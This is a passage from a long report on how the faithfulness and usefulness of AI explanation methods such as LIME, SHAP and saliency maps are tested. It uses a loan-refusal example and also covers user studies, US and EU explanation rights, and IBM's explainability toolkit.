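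Han and colleagues count the second group as failing. That seems harsh, because 5 correctly answers a different question: how much schooling adds compared with a country that has none. The test does detect the mistake of reading 5 as the effect of one more year. However, an explainer that passes the test on a linear model may still fail it on a neural network.

### Deletion tests

A deletion test works on any model. It removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the output falls, on the assumption that removing important features should do more damage. The faithfulness metric in IBM's toolkit removes one feature at a time, but many deletion tests remove features cumulatively. A version for image heatmaps, published by Samek and colleagues in 2017, replaces square regions with random pixels, starting with the region ranked highest. The score is the average fall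 over K steps:

Score = 1/(K + 1) · Σ_k [f(x) − f(x without its top k features)], for k from 0 to K

For the refused loan applicant, with removal meaning that a feature changes from 1 to 0, some possible rankings score as follows:

| Ranking, most important first | Risk after each removal | Average fall |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments, high debt, short history | 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.51 |
| High debt, late payments, short history | 0.35, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.49 |
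| Short history, late payments, high debt | 0.80, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.36 |

The test puts the rankings in a sensible order, which the toolkit's monotonicity metric could not do. But the test barely separates the first two rankings, and it doesn't account for the size of the attributions.

Like LIME's copies, the altered inputs can be unrealistic, and that alone may make the output fall. Remove and Retrain avoids this by retraining the model without the deleted features. However, it needs more access than most users of explainers have, and it tests a new model instead of the original. If late payments and high debt always occur together, a retrained model could use whichever one remains and lose no accuracy, even if the original relied entirely on the deleted one.

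The choice of replacement can determine which explainer does best. Han and colleagues ran deletion tests on a neural network for the life expectancy data. When they replaced features with zero, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and the two simpler methods did best. When they added random noise to the features, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best. A researcher who publishes a new explainer with a deletion test could therefore favour it unintentionally.

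### Randomising the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test that doesn't require knowing the correct explanation. If an explanation describes what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is erased. An explainer that always cited late payments would fail, because its explanation would stay the same after someone replaced every number in the loan formula.

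"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (2018) tested methods that draw heatmaps over images. The first test replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back in 17 stages. The second shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network did no better than chance on new images, so if its heatmaps matched those of a network trained on the correct labels, they could not be showing how images relate to those labels.

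The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which traces the output back through the network but discards negative signals, produced almost the same heatmap however many layers were random. So did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their heatmaps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard image tool that uses no trained model. A viewer who sees a bird's outline highlighted may conclude that the network recognised the bird, when the method has mostly traced edges.

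With integrated gradients, the bird was still visible in the heatmap after several stages of randomisation, but the positive and negative signs were scrambled almost immediately. The method multiplies gradients by the input's difference from a baseline, so even random gradients leave a speckled copy of the input image, and someone judging the heatmap only by eye could miss the change.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes how much these results show about the methods themselves, because it found that the outcome depends on the data and the task. Its tests used images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and gave a visibly different heatmap for a random network, so it passed. When an image contains a single object, a good heatmap and an edge detector may highlight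 much the same pixels.

Both findings can be true because guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, yet produce heatmaps of ordinary photographs that may look the same whether or not the network has learned anything. Users still have reason to avoid it for such photographs. Adebayo and colleagues described their tests as a step towards more rigorous evaluation, not a verdict on existing methods. Passing the tests is only a minimum requirement, since an explanation can change with the model and still be wrong.

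### The disagreement problem

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explainers at work. 22 said they almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree, which may give users more reason to test each one. Nearly all the interviewees thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers from different methods. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction.

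Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of features that two explanations have in common among their top k:

Feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

Three stricter versions also require a shared feature to have the same rank, the same sign, or both. The other two measures compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features. One uses a rank correlation, and the other counts the pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

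SHAP gives two different but correct explanations for the refused applicant when used with two of the earlier baselines. The top two features are late payments and high debt when the baseline is someone with none of the features, and late payments and short history when it is someone with only high debt. The two explanations have a feature agreement of 0.5 and a rank correlation of 0.5, and they put two of the three pairs of features in the same order.

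To measure disagreement on real data, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients:

| Data | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal risk scores, 7 features | Rank correlation between each of 15 pairs of methods, for a neural network | Negative on multiple cases for 10 of the pairs |
| News sentences | Same word at the same rank, among the top 11 | Below 0.1 for most pairs |
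| Photographs divided into patches | Rank correlation between LIME and SHAP | 0.90 |
| Photographs, pixel by pixel | Rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad | 0.001 |

The methods tended to disagree more when there were more features and the models were more complex. The photographs are an exception because two methods can agree closely about a few patches, which shows how much the unit of explanation matters.

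In a second study, 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry, each saw five pairs of explanations for a criminal risk model. They judged that 68% of the pairs mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers chose the pairs to show different levels of agreement, so this figure doesn't estimate how often methods disagree in practice. When explanations disagreed, people chose SHAP 67% of the time it was an option, and gradient times input 7% of the time. Their main reasons were that one method had better theory or was newer (33%), that one explanation fitted their intuition (32%), or that LIME and SHAP suit data in tables (23%).

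None of these reasons shows that the chosen explanation is faithful. Relying on intuition is the most worrying, because it favours plausible explanations and could lead someone to reject an accurate explanation of a model that has learned something absurd. Fourteen participants said they had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Half of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two suggested measuring faithfulness.

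*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the target model so that explainers agree more about its decisions. This could help if it makes the model simpler near each case, but the explainers could still agree on a wrong explanation. Galinkin (2022) notes in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* that someone can deliberately build a biased model whose explanations look harmless.

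### Each method fits a different approximation

Han and colleagues argue that disagreement is what users should expect. They proved that eight popular methods all fit a weighted sum near one case, as LIME does openly. The methods differ in which altered copies of the case they use, and in whether the weighted sum has to match the model's outputs or its gradients. Six of them are:

| Method | Copies of the case | What the weighted sum matches |
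|---|---|---|
| LIME | Some features switched off, with copies near the case counting most | Outputs |
| SHAP | Some features switched off, with nearly full and nearly empty copies counting most | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One feature switched off at a time | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Random noise added to every feature | Gradients |
| Plain gradient | The same, as the noise shrinks to nothing | Gradients |
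| Integrated gradients | The whole case scaled down towards zero | Gradients |

A weighted sum that fits one set of copies may fit another badly. Han and colleagues call their version of this a "no free lunch" theorem. However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, its error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the gap between the target model and the best weighted sum.

The loan model shows where the gap comes from. Take the four applicants with a short credit history. Add the scores of the one with both problems and the one with neither, then subtract the other two:

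0.85 + 0.15 − 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.40

This calculation gives zero for any weighted sum. The errors on the four applicants must therefore total at least 0.40, ignoring their signs, so at least one score must be wrong by 0.10 or more. Changing the weights only changes which applicants get the errors.

Han and colleagues recommend choosing the neighbourhood first and then the method that fits it. For yes/no features they suggest LIME, SHAP or occlusion, and for continuous features the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or a version of LIME that adds noise. This is better than choosing the newest method, but a loan applicant may not know whether the relevant neighbourhood is a small change in income or a different financial history. The framework also does not cover Grad-CAM or guided backpropagation.

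Sarpong and Commey similarly trace many disagreements to hidden choices, such as the baseline or which copies of an input count as local. They propose a ten-item checklist for researchers who publish attributions. Reporting these choices would let a reader see whether two explanations answer the same question, though it wouldn't make them agree.

### What attributions cannot guarantee

An applicant who sees a positive attribution for debt will probably conclude that less debt would lower the risk. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this inference can fail to improve on guessing. Their paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024.

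The main theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, as both SHAP and integrated gradients do. Completeness, also called local accuracy, means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output on the baseline. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

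The theorem also makes two assumptions. The first is that features vary continuously around the case, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the small range the user is asking about. The second is that the target model comes from a family, such as ordinary neural networks, that is flexible enough to behave one way near the case and another way further away.

Suppose a lender's model uses only debt as a percentage of income. The applicant is at 50% and the baseline is no debt:

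| Debt | Risk in model A | Risk in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (baseline) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 50% (the applicant) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 0.44 | 0.30 |

With only one feature, completeness fixes the attribution at 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 for both models. Cutting debt to 40% would lower the risk by 0.04 in model A but raise it by 0.10 in model B. A third model could be flat around 50% and still have an attribution of 0.20 for debt. The attribution correctly describes the difference from the baseline, but the applicant can't tell from it whether to raise or lower their debt.

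The theorem extends this to any two kinds of local behaviour, such as rising and falling. Whatever rule a user applies to the attribution to decide between them, its guaranteed success rates on rising and falling models can't add up to more than 100%. Tossing a coin already reaches that limit, with 50% on each.

This is a worst-case result, and real networks might be less extreme than model B. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested networks trained on eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They nudged one feature at a time to see how the model responded, then checked whether the attributions predicted the response. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

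People use SHAP to predict the effects of small changes, though its mathematics was arguably never meant for that. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that particular eligibility rules had no effect on the trials' survival results.

Attributions still describe a model's behaviour correctly if the model is linear, and the plain gradient is reliable for extremely small changes to the input. For larger changes, the user can skip the attribution and query the model repeatedly, as long as there is a limit on how steeply the output can change. In one example, a user wants to know whether changing features by 5% could move the output by more than 1%. With one feature, the formula gives a 40% chance that a random query reveals such an effect, so five queries would find it 92% of the time. With ten features that have to change together,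 the chance is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000, and the user needs roughly 20,000 queries, which may still be practical for a fast loan model.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) concludes that common local explanations reveal nothing about the target model beyond its prediction if the user assumes little or nothing about the model. They become informative once the user can assume that the model is simple or that its output changes smoothly with its input. A lender might be able to justify that assumption by restricting how it trains the model.

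*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a proof, checked by the software Lean, that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order. If late payments and high debt nearly always occur together, one accurate model may rely mainly on late payments and another on debt. A ranking that is faithful to each model must change between them, so it isn't stable. This matters to a lender that retrains its model every month, or to a scientist who wants to know which feature matters in the world. A ranking for one fixed model can still be faithful.

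### When the tests rank explanations differently

The remaining hope is that a good enough test could identify the most faithful explanation. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that three established criteria can each choose a different winner:

- Infidelity is the average squared error when the attributions predict how the output will change. Lower is better.
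- Sufficiency is the fall in the output when the model receives only the features the explanation selects. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness is the fall when the model receives everything except those features. Higher is better.

Their example model has four yes/no features, A to D, and a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing a single feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use each explanation's top two features.

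| Attributions for A, B, C, D | Top two | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A and B | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B and C | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C and D | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The first explanation perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature. But A and B produce a score of only 1 by themselves, so this explanation comes last on the other two criteria. The model isn't especially strange, since adding a feature never lowers its score. The example proves that the criteria can conflict, but not that they commonly do.

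Shanklin and colleagues argue that the conflict arises because each criterion tests a different reading of an explanation, not because of measurement error. A list such as "late payments and high debt" could mean that these features were enough for the refusal, or that the refusal depended on them. They rewrote eight criteria in a common form and found that the criteria differ in which altered inputs they compare, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how they combine the results.

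Shanklin and colleagues recommend deciding what an explanation has to show in its setting, choosing a criterion that tests whether it does, and publishing the choice with its justification. They apply this to the notices that US lenders must send after refusing credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed calculating Shapley values against an approved applicant and naming the factors with the largest shares, and their illustration used a strong applicant as the baseline. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a baseline applicant who only just qualified, because the notice should show where the application fell short of approval. One method suggested in the official guidance also compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score.

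In the loan example, that baseline again gives zero to the features it shares with the refused applicant. The approved applicant closest to the threshold has late payments and a short history, so the refused applicant's notice would name only the high debt, even though the lender would also have granted the loan without the late payments.

Interactions between factors cause more trouble for Shapley values. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to a risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally between credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the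 notice. If the lender had recorded the credit use wrongly, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case but would fail when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice open. Unlike a bare claim of faithfulness, their approach gives an auditor something specific to challenge, though it doesn't produce a universal score.

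### What faithful explanations can support in science

Scientists often explain a model hoping to learn about the phenomenon it predicts. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of a reliable model can suggest how the phenomenon might work. To treat that suggestion as a serious hypothesis, scientists need support from outside the model, such as established theory, evidence from similar systems they already understand, or an experiment on the phenomenon.

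Suppose the loan model predicts defaults well, and a faithful explanation shows that it treats late payments as three times as serious for people with high debt. An economist might suspect that debt prevents people from recovering after a missed payment, but the same pattern could arise because losing a job causes both problems. More accurate SHAP values couldn't distinguish between these possibilities, but a trial that reduced some borrowers' debts might.

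## Whether explanations help the people who receive them

Even a faithful explanation helps only if the person who receives it can use it. Researchers have run experiments on three possible uses, which for a loan officer would be predicting the model's decisions, noticing its mistakes, and making better lending decisions with its help. An explanation can be good for one of these and useless for another. Loan applicants never use the model but may have a legal right to know why its output counted against them.

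### Predicting what the model will do

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear regression model. Some participants saw the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. The formula is a perfectly faithful explanation of the model, so unfaithfulness can't account for any failure to help.

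The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two features or eight, with its formula either visible or hidden. The fifth group had no model. The two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded prediction for nearly all the apartments, so only the presentation differed.

Before seeing each prediction, participants guessed what it would be. Those who saw the two-feature formula guessed most accurately, while those who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, even worse than people who saw no formula. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US median, gave the same results. In its 2018 competition, FICO mostly scored this ability to predict a model's output.

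Questionnaires are weaker evidence, because people can feel that they understand a model when they don't. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. One of these studies randomly assigned 118 people to receive explanations based on counterfactuals, LIME or layerwise relevance propagation. Counterfactuals scored highest for understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not medical experts, and greater trust is good only if the model is reliable.

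### Catching the model's mistakes

The last two apartments in the first experiment had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high. The reason was visible in the formula, but people who saw the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't.

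The other unusual apartment was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms. Here too, people who saw the formula made larger errors than people who saw only the predictions, and people who had no model did best.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that seeing the formula put participants at a disadvantage because it overloaded them with information. They tested this in their fourth experiment by telling some participants that the apartment had an unusual layout. Among those participants, the disadvantage essentially disappeared.

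A model can also go wrong by learning a shortcut, as the husky classifier did with snow. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied cases where the user doesn't know what shortcut to look for. They planted artificial cues in training images so that they would know which models relied on a shortcut. They tested feature attributions, concept-based explanations, and rankings of the most influential training examples.

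All three were ineffective when the user didn't know the cue in advance, especially for cues that were hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attributions also raised false alarms by pointing to cues the model didn't use. An auditor who already suspects that a lender's model relies on postcodes can look for them in its explanations, but these results suggest that explanations are unlikely to reveal a problem nobody has thought of.

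*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more favorable conclusion about some explainers. It tests whether explanations of a model with a shortcut differ from explanations of a model without one. A difference means the explanations contain some information about the shortcut. But a bank usually has no version of its model without the shortcut for comparison, so its staff could still miss signs of it.

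### Making better decisions

To measure what an explanation adds, an experiment needs to compare the same advice with and without it. Jabbour and colleagues did this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a 2023 study in the medical journal JAMA. They asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. Some cases came with advice from a reasonably accurate model and some with advice from a deliberately biased one, such as one that favoured pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model.

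In a similar study described in the medical imaging review, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans with no AI, then with a model's prediction, and then with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap.

| Change in accuracy compared with no AI | Advice only | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Clinicians, biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |
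| Neurosurgeons | +5.2 points | +6.0 points |

The heatmaps fell far short of undoing the biased model's damage, and their apparent benefit of about two points could be due to chance. For the neurosurgeons, the heatmap added 0.8 points, or one more correct scan for every five surgeons. This gain was not statistically significant either, and some of it may be due to practice because the three conditions came one after another.

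The result was similar for ordinary apartments. People with the two-feature formula followed the model's predictions no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model, although both groups would have been more accurate if they had copied the model. In the first experiment, the formula group reported slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but used it no differently.

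Some studies are more encouraging. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to identify deceptive texts, and found that all three types of explanation reliably improved their accuracy. It also estimated how much participants in this and a second text experiment could gain over having only the AI's prediction if they made full use of the texts, which was roughly 10% in one and 15% in the other. An explanation can help people get some of that gain by directing them to words they would otherwise overlook. They can then judge those words for themselves, whereas a surgeon may find it harder to judge a highlighted patch of a scan.

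In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, 121 participants diagnosed strep throat. With a standard clinical rule, they identified 10% of the patients who had it. With AI advice, they identified 60% to 62%. One of the three groups saw the model's performance characteristics instead of an explanation of each case, and its average was almost the same as those of the groups that saw feature contributions or similar examples. The improvement therefore probably came from the advice rather than the explanations, although no group received the advice without supporting information.

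The most recent meta-analysis covers only generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone by an average of 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

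People gained more from working with an AI, compared with working alone, when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This partly revises the discouraging conclusion from the earlier experiments, but it is only a correlation across studies. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. A chatbot's account of its own answer is also very different from a SHAP chart, so the result may not apply to the explainers that banks use.

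### Over-reliance and what reduces it

Over-reliance means following a model's advice when it is wrong. The clinicians did this with the biased model, and so did the people who overpriced the apartment with three bathrooms. One cause is anchoring, in which people start from the number in front of them and adjust it too little. An explanation can make over-reliance worse by taking up attention the person needs for the case. It may also make the advice seem better supported than it is, much as the officer in IBM's credit demonstration drew a reason to refuse Robert from a list of similar customers.

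The warning about unusual apartments reduced over-reliance, and the evidence is good because it comes from a comparison within one randomised experiment. Asking people to decide first may also help. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 1,000 people estimate all twelve prices before introducing the model. Participants who then saw the model's formula corrected its mistakes better than those in the first two experiments. This evidence is less certain because the third experiment also differed in other ways, including a shorter training phase.

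A bank could copy both measures cheaply and without a better explainer. The loan officer would record a decision before seeing the model's score, and the software would flag applicants unlike most of those in the training data.

A third option is to tell people how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) found only ten studies that gave participants feedback on their performance during the main task. This is hard to do in lending, because defaults can take years to appear and the bank never learns whether someone it refused would have repaid.

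### What a US lender must tell a refused applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give refused applicants the main reasons for the decision or tell them how to request those reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, the reasons must be specific, so a lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. The reasons must also be factors the lender actually used, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why each factor counted against the applicant.

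If a credit report contributed to the refusal, a separate rule requires the lender to name the company that supplied it, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). The applicant can then check the report for errors.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, applied these duties to AI in two circulars. In the first, from 2022, it said lenders can't use an algorithm so complex that they can't give accurate reasons for their refusals. According to FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements*, lenders remain responsible even when another company supplies the model. In the second circular, the CFPB warned lenders against ticking the closest reason on its sample form if that wasn't the real one.

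The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. Its Federal Register notice (2025) calls the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both as withdrawn in April 2026. NCLC (2025), a consumer law organisation, advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

Lenders must still give reasons for refusals, because the act and Regulation B require them. The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns refusal notices. However, official pressure on lenders to apply the duty strictly to AI has weakened.

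In November 2026 the advocacy group Better Markets criticised a new AI framework from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The group said the framework ignores the risk that AI will reject creditworthy people without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). Banks would still have to give reasons, but such a gap could make examiners less likely to check whether those reasons are accurate.

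Some states are adding their own requirements. From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). Banks could meet these requirements without using an explainer.

### The right to an explanation in the European Union

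In 2017 Wachter and colleagues read the GDPR as containing no binding right to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice decided otherwise on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22 (described in SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation*, 2026). The case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

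The court held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The person must also be able to challenge the decision. Handing over the algorithm or describing every step of the calculation isn't enough, because few people could follow either. The court suggested that it could be appropriate for the company to say how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to the counterfactuals that Wachter and colleagues had proposed. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

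This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Since 20 November 2026, the rules of a revised consumer credit directive have gone further, entitling consumers to an explanation of a credit assessment that merely involves automated processing, and to a review by a person.

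Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (text reproduced in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, 2024). The right covers most of the high-risk systems listed in the act's Annex III, including those that assess creditworthiness, when a decision based on their output seriously affects a person. This right matters most when a human officer makes the final decision, because the GDPR right may not apply there.

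Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the original start date listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. Amendments adopted in summer 2026 postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, but those rules are in Chapter III of the act and Article 86 is in a different chapter. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* says the amendments don't change the dates of obligations they don't specifically address.

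A lender could still dispute this by arguing that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, because the postponed rules include those that classify a system as high-risk. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. The applicant's reading seems better, but a court may have to decide.

### Would an explainer's output be enough?

The table applies these duties to the refused applicant with late payments, high debt and a short credit history. The answers are judgments about an invented case, not settled law.

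| Output | US refusal notice | GDPR explanation | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME: late payments 0.50, high debt 0.40, short history 0.05 | Yes, if the lender names the first two | Not alone | Not alone |
| SHAP: late payments 0.40, high debt 0.30, short history 0.05 | Yes, if the lender names the first two | Not alone | Not alone |
| Counterfactual: approved with lower debt | No | Not alone | Not alone |
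| Pertinent positive: late payments and high debt are enough for a refusal | Yes | Not alone | Not alone |

The US notice requirement is the easiest to satisfy because it calls for only the main reasons. CEM's pertinent positive fits it best, since it lists only the two causes of the refusal. A lender using LIME or SHAP has to decide how many features to list, and listing all three would include credit history, which never changes a decision. The SHAP list also depends on the baseline, and with a more complicated model LIME's list could change between runs, which would be hard to defend in court. The counterfactual doesn't meet the requirement because it leaves out the late payments.

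The GDPR requires more, because the applicant must be able to challenge the decision. If the bank recorded the late payments by mistake, the counterfactual about debt would give the applicant no reason to check the payment record. The SHAP list would, but it could mislead them about the debt. Paying off the debt would lower the score from 0.85 to 0.35, and the bank would approve the loan. But an applicant who subtracted debt's 0.30 from 0.85 would get 0.55 and conclude that paying it off wouldn't be enough. LIME has a further problem, because its weights describe a model fitted around the applicant, which may not count as the procedure "actually applied".

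Article 86 also requires the bank to explain how it used the score, and no explainer produces that information. The applicant needs to know that the bank refuses anyone who scores 0.50 or more, and whether an officer could have overruled the model.

In a few sentences, the bank could give this applicant a good explanation. It looked at their payment record, debt and credit history, and it refuses anyone with both late payments and high debt. With only one of these problems, they would have received the loan, and a longer credit history would have made no difference. The bank can write this because the loan model is small enough to read. For a large neural network, it would have to combine the results of several explainers and check each statement by querying the model.

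## IBM's toolkits since 2020: new methods, reported uses and language models

In 2020 IBM donated AI Explainability 360 to the LF AI Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that hosts open-source AI projects, along with a toolkit for detecting bias in models and another for defending models against attacks. The donation gave the Linux Foundation control of all three, according to TechTarget's *IBM donates AI ethics tools to Linux Foundation*. On 22 September LF AI (2020) announced that the toolkits had entered incubation, the foundation's first stage for projects. A 2024 project list from LF AI & Data, as the foundation is now called, shows that the security toolkit had graduated from incubation but AI Explainability 360 had not.

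### The uses IBM reported in 2021

Two years after the release, Arya and colleagues described how organisations had used the toolkit. A large financial institution had asked IBM to train its data science team, which wanted to answer four questions about each of its models:

| The bank's question | Methods IBM matched to it |
|---|---|
| Which features generally matter most? | BRCG, GLRM, ProfWeight |
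| Which features drove this decision? | LIME, SHAP |
| What small change would alter this decision? | CEM, CEM-MAF |
| Do similar inputs get the same decision? | ProtoDash |

The toolkit inspired some of the questions, as Arya and colleagues acknowledge, so the match is less impressive than it looks. Some of the answers are also weak. BRCG and GLRM describe the bank's model only if the team trains them on that model's outputs. ProtoDash, when used as in IBM's credit tutorial, searches only past cases that got the same decision, so it would miss any similar applicant whom the model treated differently, the subject of the fourth question.

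The second user was a chip manufacturer that relied on a model to estimate quality during etching, because direct measurement takes expensive tools and up to several days. Its engineers wanted a small decision tree they could read. ProfWeight improved the tree's accuracy by about 13%, which is probably the same factory result that the original ProfWeight paper reported. The tree's top features included certain pressures and acid concentrations, and the time since the last cleaning. An engineer began to control some of these more tightly, and the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%.

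In this industry, a 1% increase in yield can save billions of dollars. But Arya and colleagues do not compare the results with a production line that kept its old settings, so something else may have caused part of the rise. If the tighter control did work, its success is evidence for readable models more than for post-hoc explanation, because the engineers acted on what they read in the tree.

The third user, the IT division of a large corporation, had a model that sorted customer complaints into a few hundred categories with almost 95% accuracy. Staff distrusted it because nobody could explain its mistakes. Experts judged about 80% of CEM's explanations of misclassified complaints reasonable, compared with 40% for an earlier method that resembled LIME. The experts said CEM's explanations usually showed that the mistake was acceptable. These ratings measured the explanations' plausibility,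 not their faithfulness to the model. An explainer that makes mistakes look acceptable could lead people to trust a model too much.

A major financial regulator also consulted IBM about updating its rules on explainability. All of these accounts come from the developers, who published no controls for any of them. The toolkit's first place in FICO's competition is better evidence, because FICO ran the test.

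Arya and colleagues expected to add four more methods, based on counterfactuals and the influence of training examples, by December 2021. They planned to release them in version 0.2.2, but the project went straight from 0.2.1 to 0.3.0, and none of the four is in that version's list of methods.

### Version 0.3.0: explaining where two models differ

Version 0.3.0 of AI Explainability 360, released in 2023, added nine methods to the existing ten. One of them, Interpretable Model Differencing (IMD), finds rules that describe where two classifiers disagree. It needs only the training data and black-box access to both models, according to the release notes on GitHub, Trusted-AI's *AI Explainability Toolkit v0.3.0*.

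Suppose the lender replaces its loan model with a stricter version that refuses anyone with a risk of 0.30 or more. IMD draws a joint surrogate tree, a single tree that shows where the models agree and where they don't. For the two loan models, it could look like this:

| Branch | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| No late payments | Approve | Approve |
| Late payments and high debt | Refuse | Refuse |
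| Late payments and low debt | Approve | Refuse |

The lender needs to know what is in the last row before it switches. Comparing two separate surrogates would be less reliable. If the models disagreed about 2% of applicants and each surrogate was wrong about 5%, most of the apparent differences could be surrogate errors. A joint tree is still an approximation, but the lender can check any rule by running both models on applicants who fit it.

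*Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (2023) proposes a simpler method for the same task, called DeltaXplainer. It runs both models on a dataset, labels each case by whether they agree, and fits a decision tree to the labels. For the lender, the tree would give the rule "late payments and low debt". The rule shows which applicants are affected but not which model refuses them, so the lender would have to check. The user sets a minimum number of cases for each leaf of the tree. A high minimum keeps the rules short but could hide a disagreement that affects only a few applicants.

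### Nearest neighbours and pairs of features

CEM needs the target model's gradients and can produce impossible values, such as the 21.4 satisfactory accounts it recommended for an applicant in IBM's credit tutorial. The new Nearest Neighbor Contrastive Explainer needs only black-box access, and it searches a dataset for the closest real case that got a different decision. It uses an autoencoder to measure closeness.

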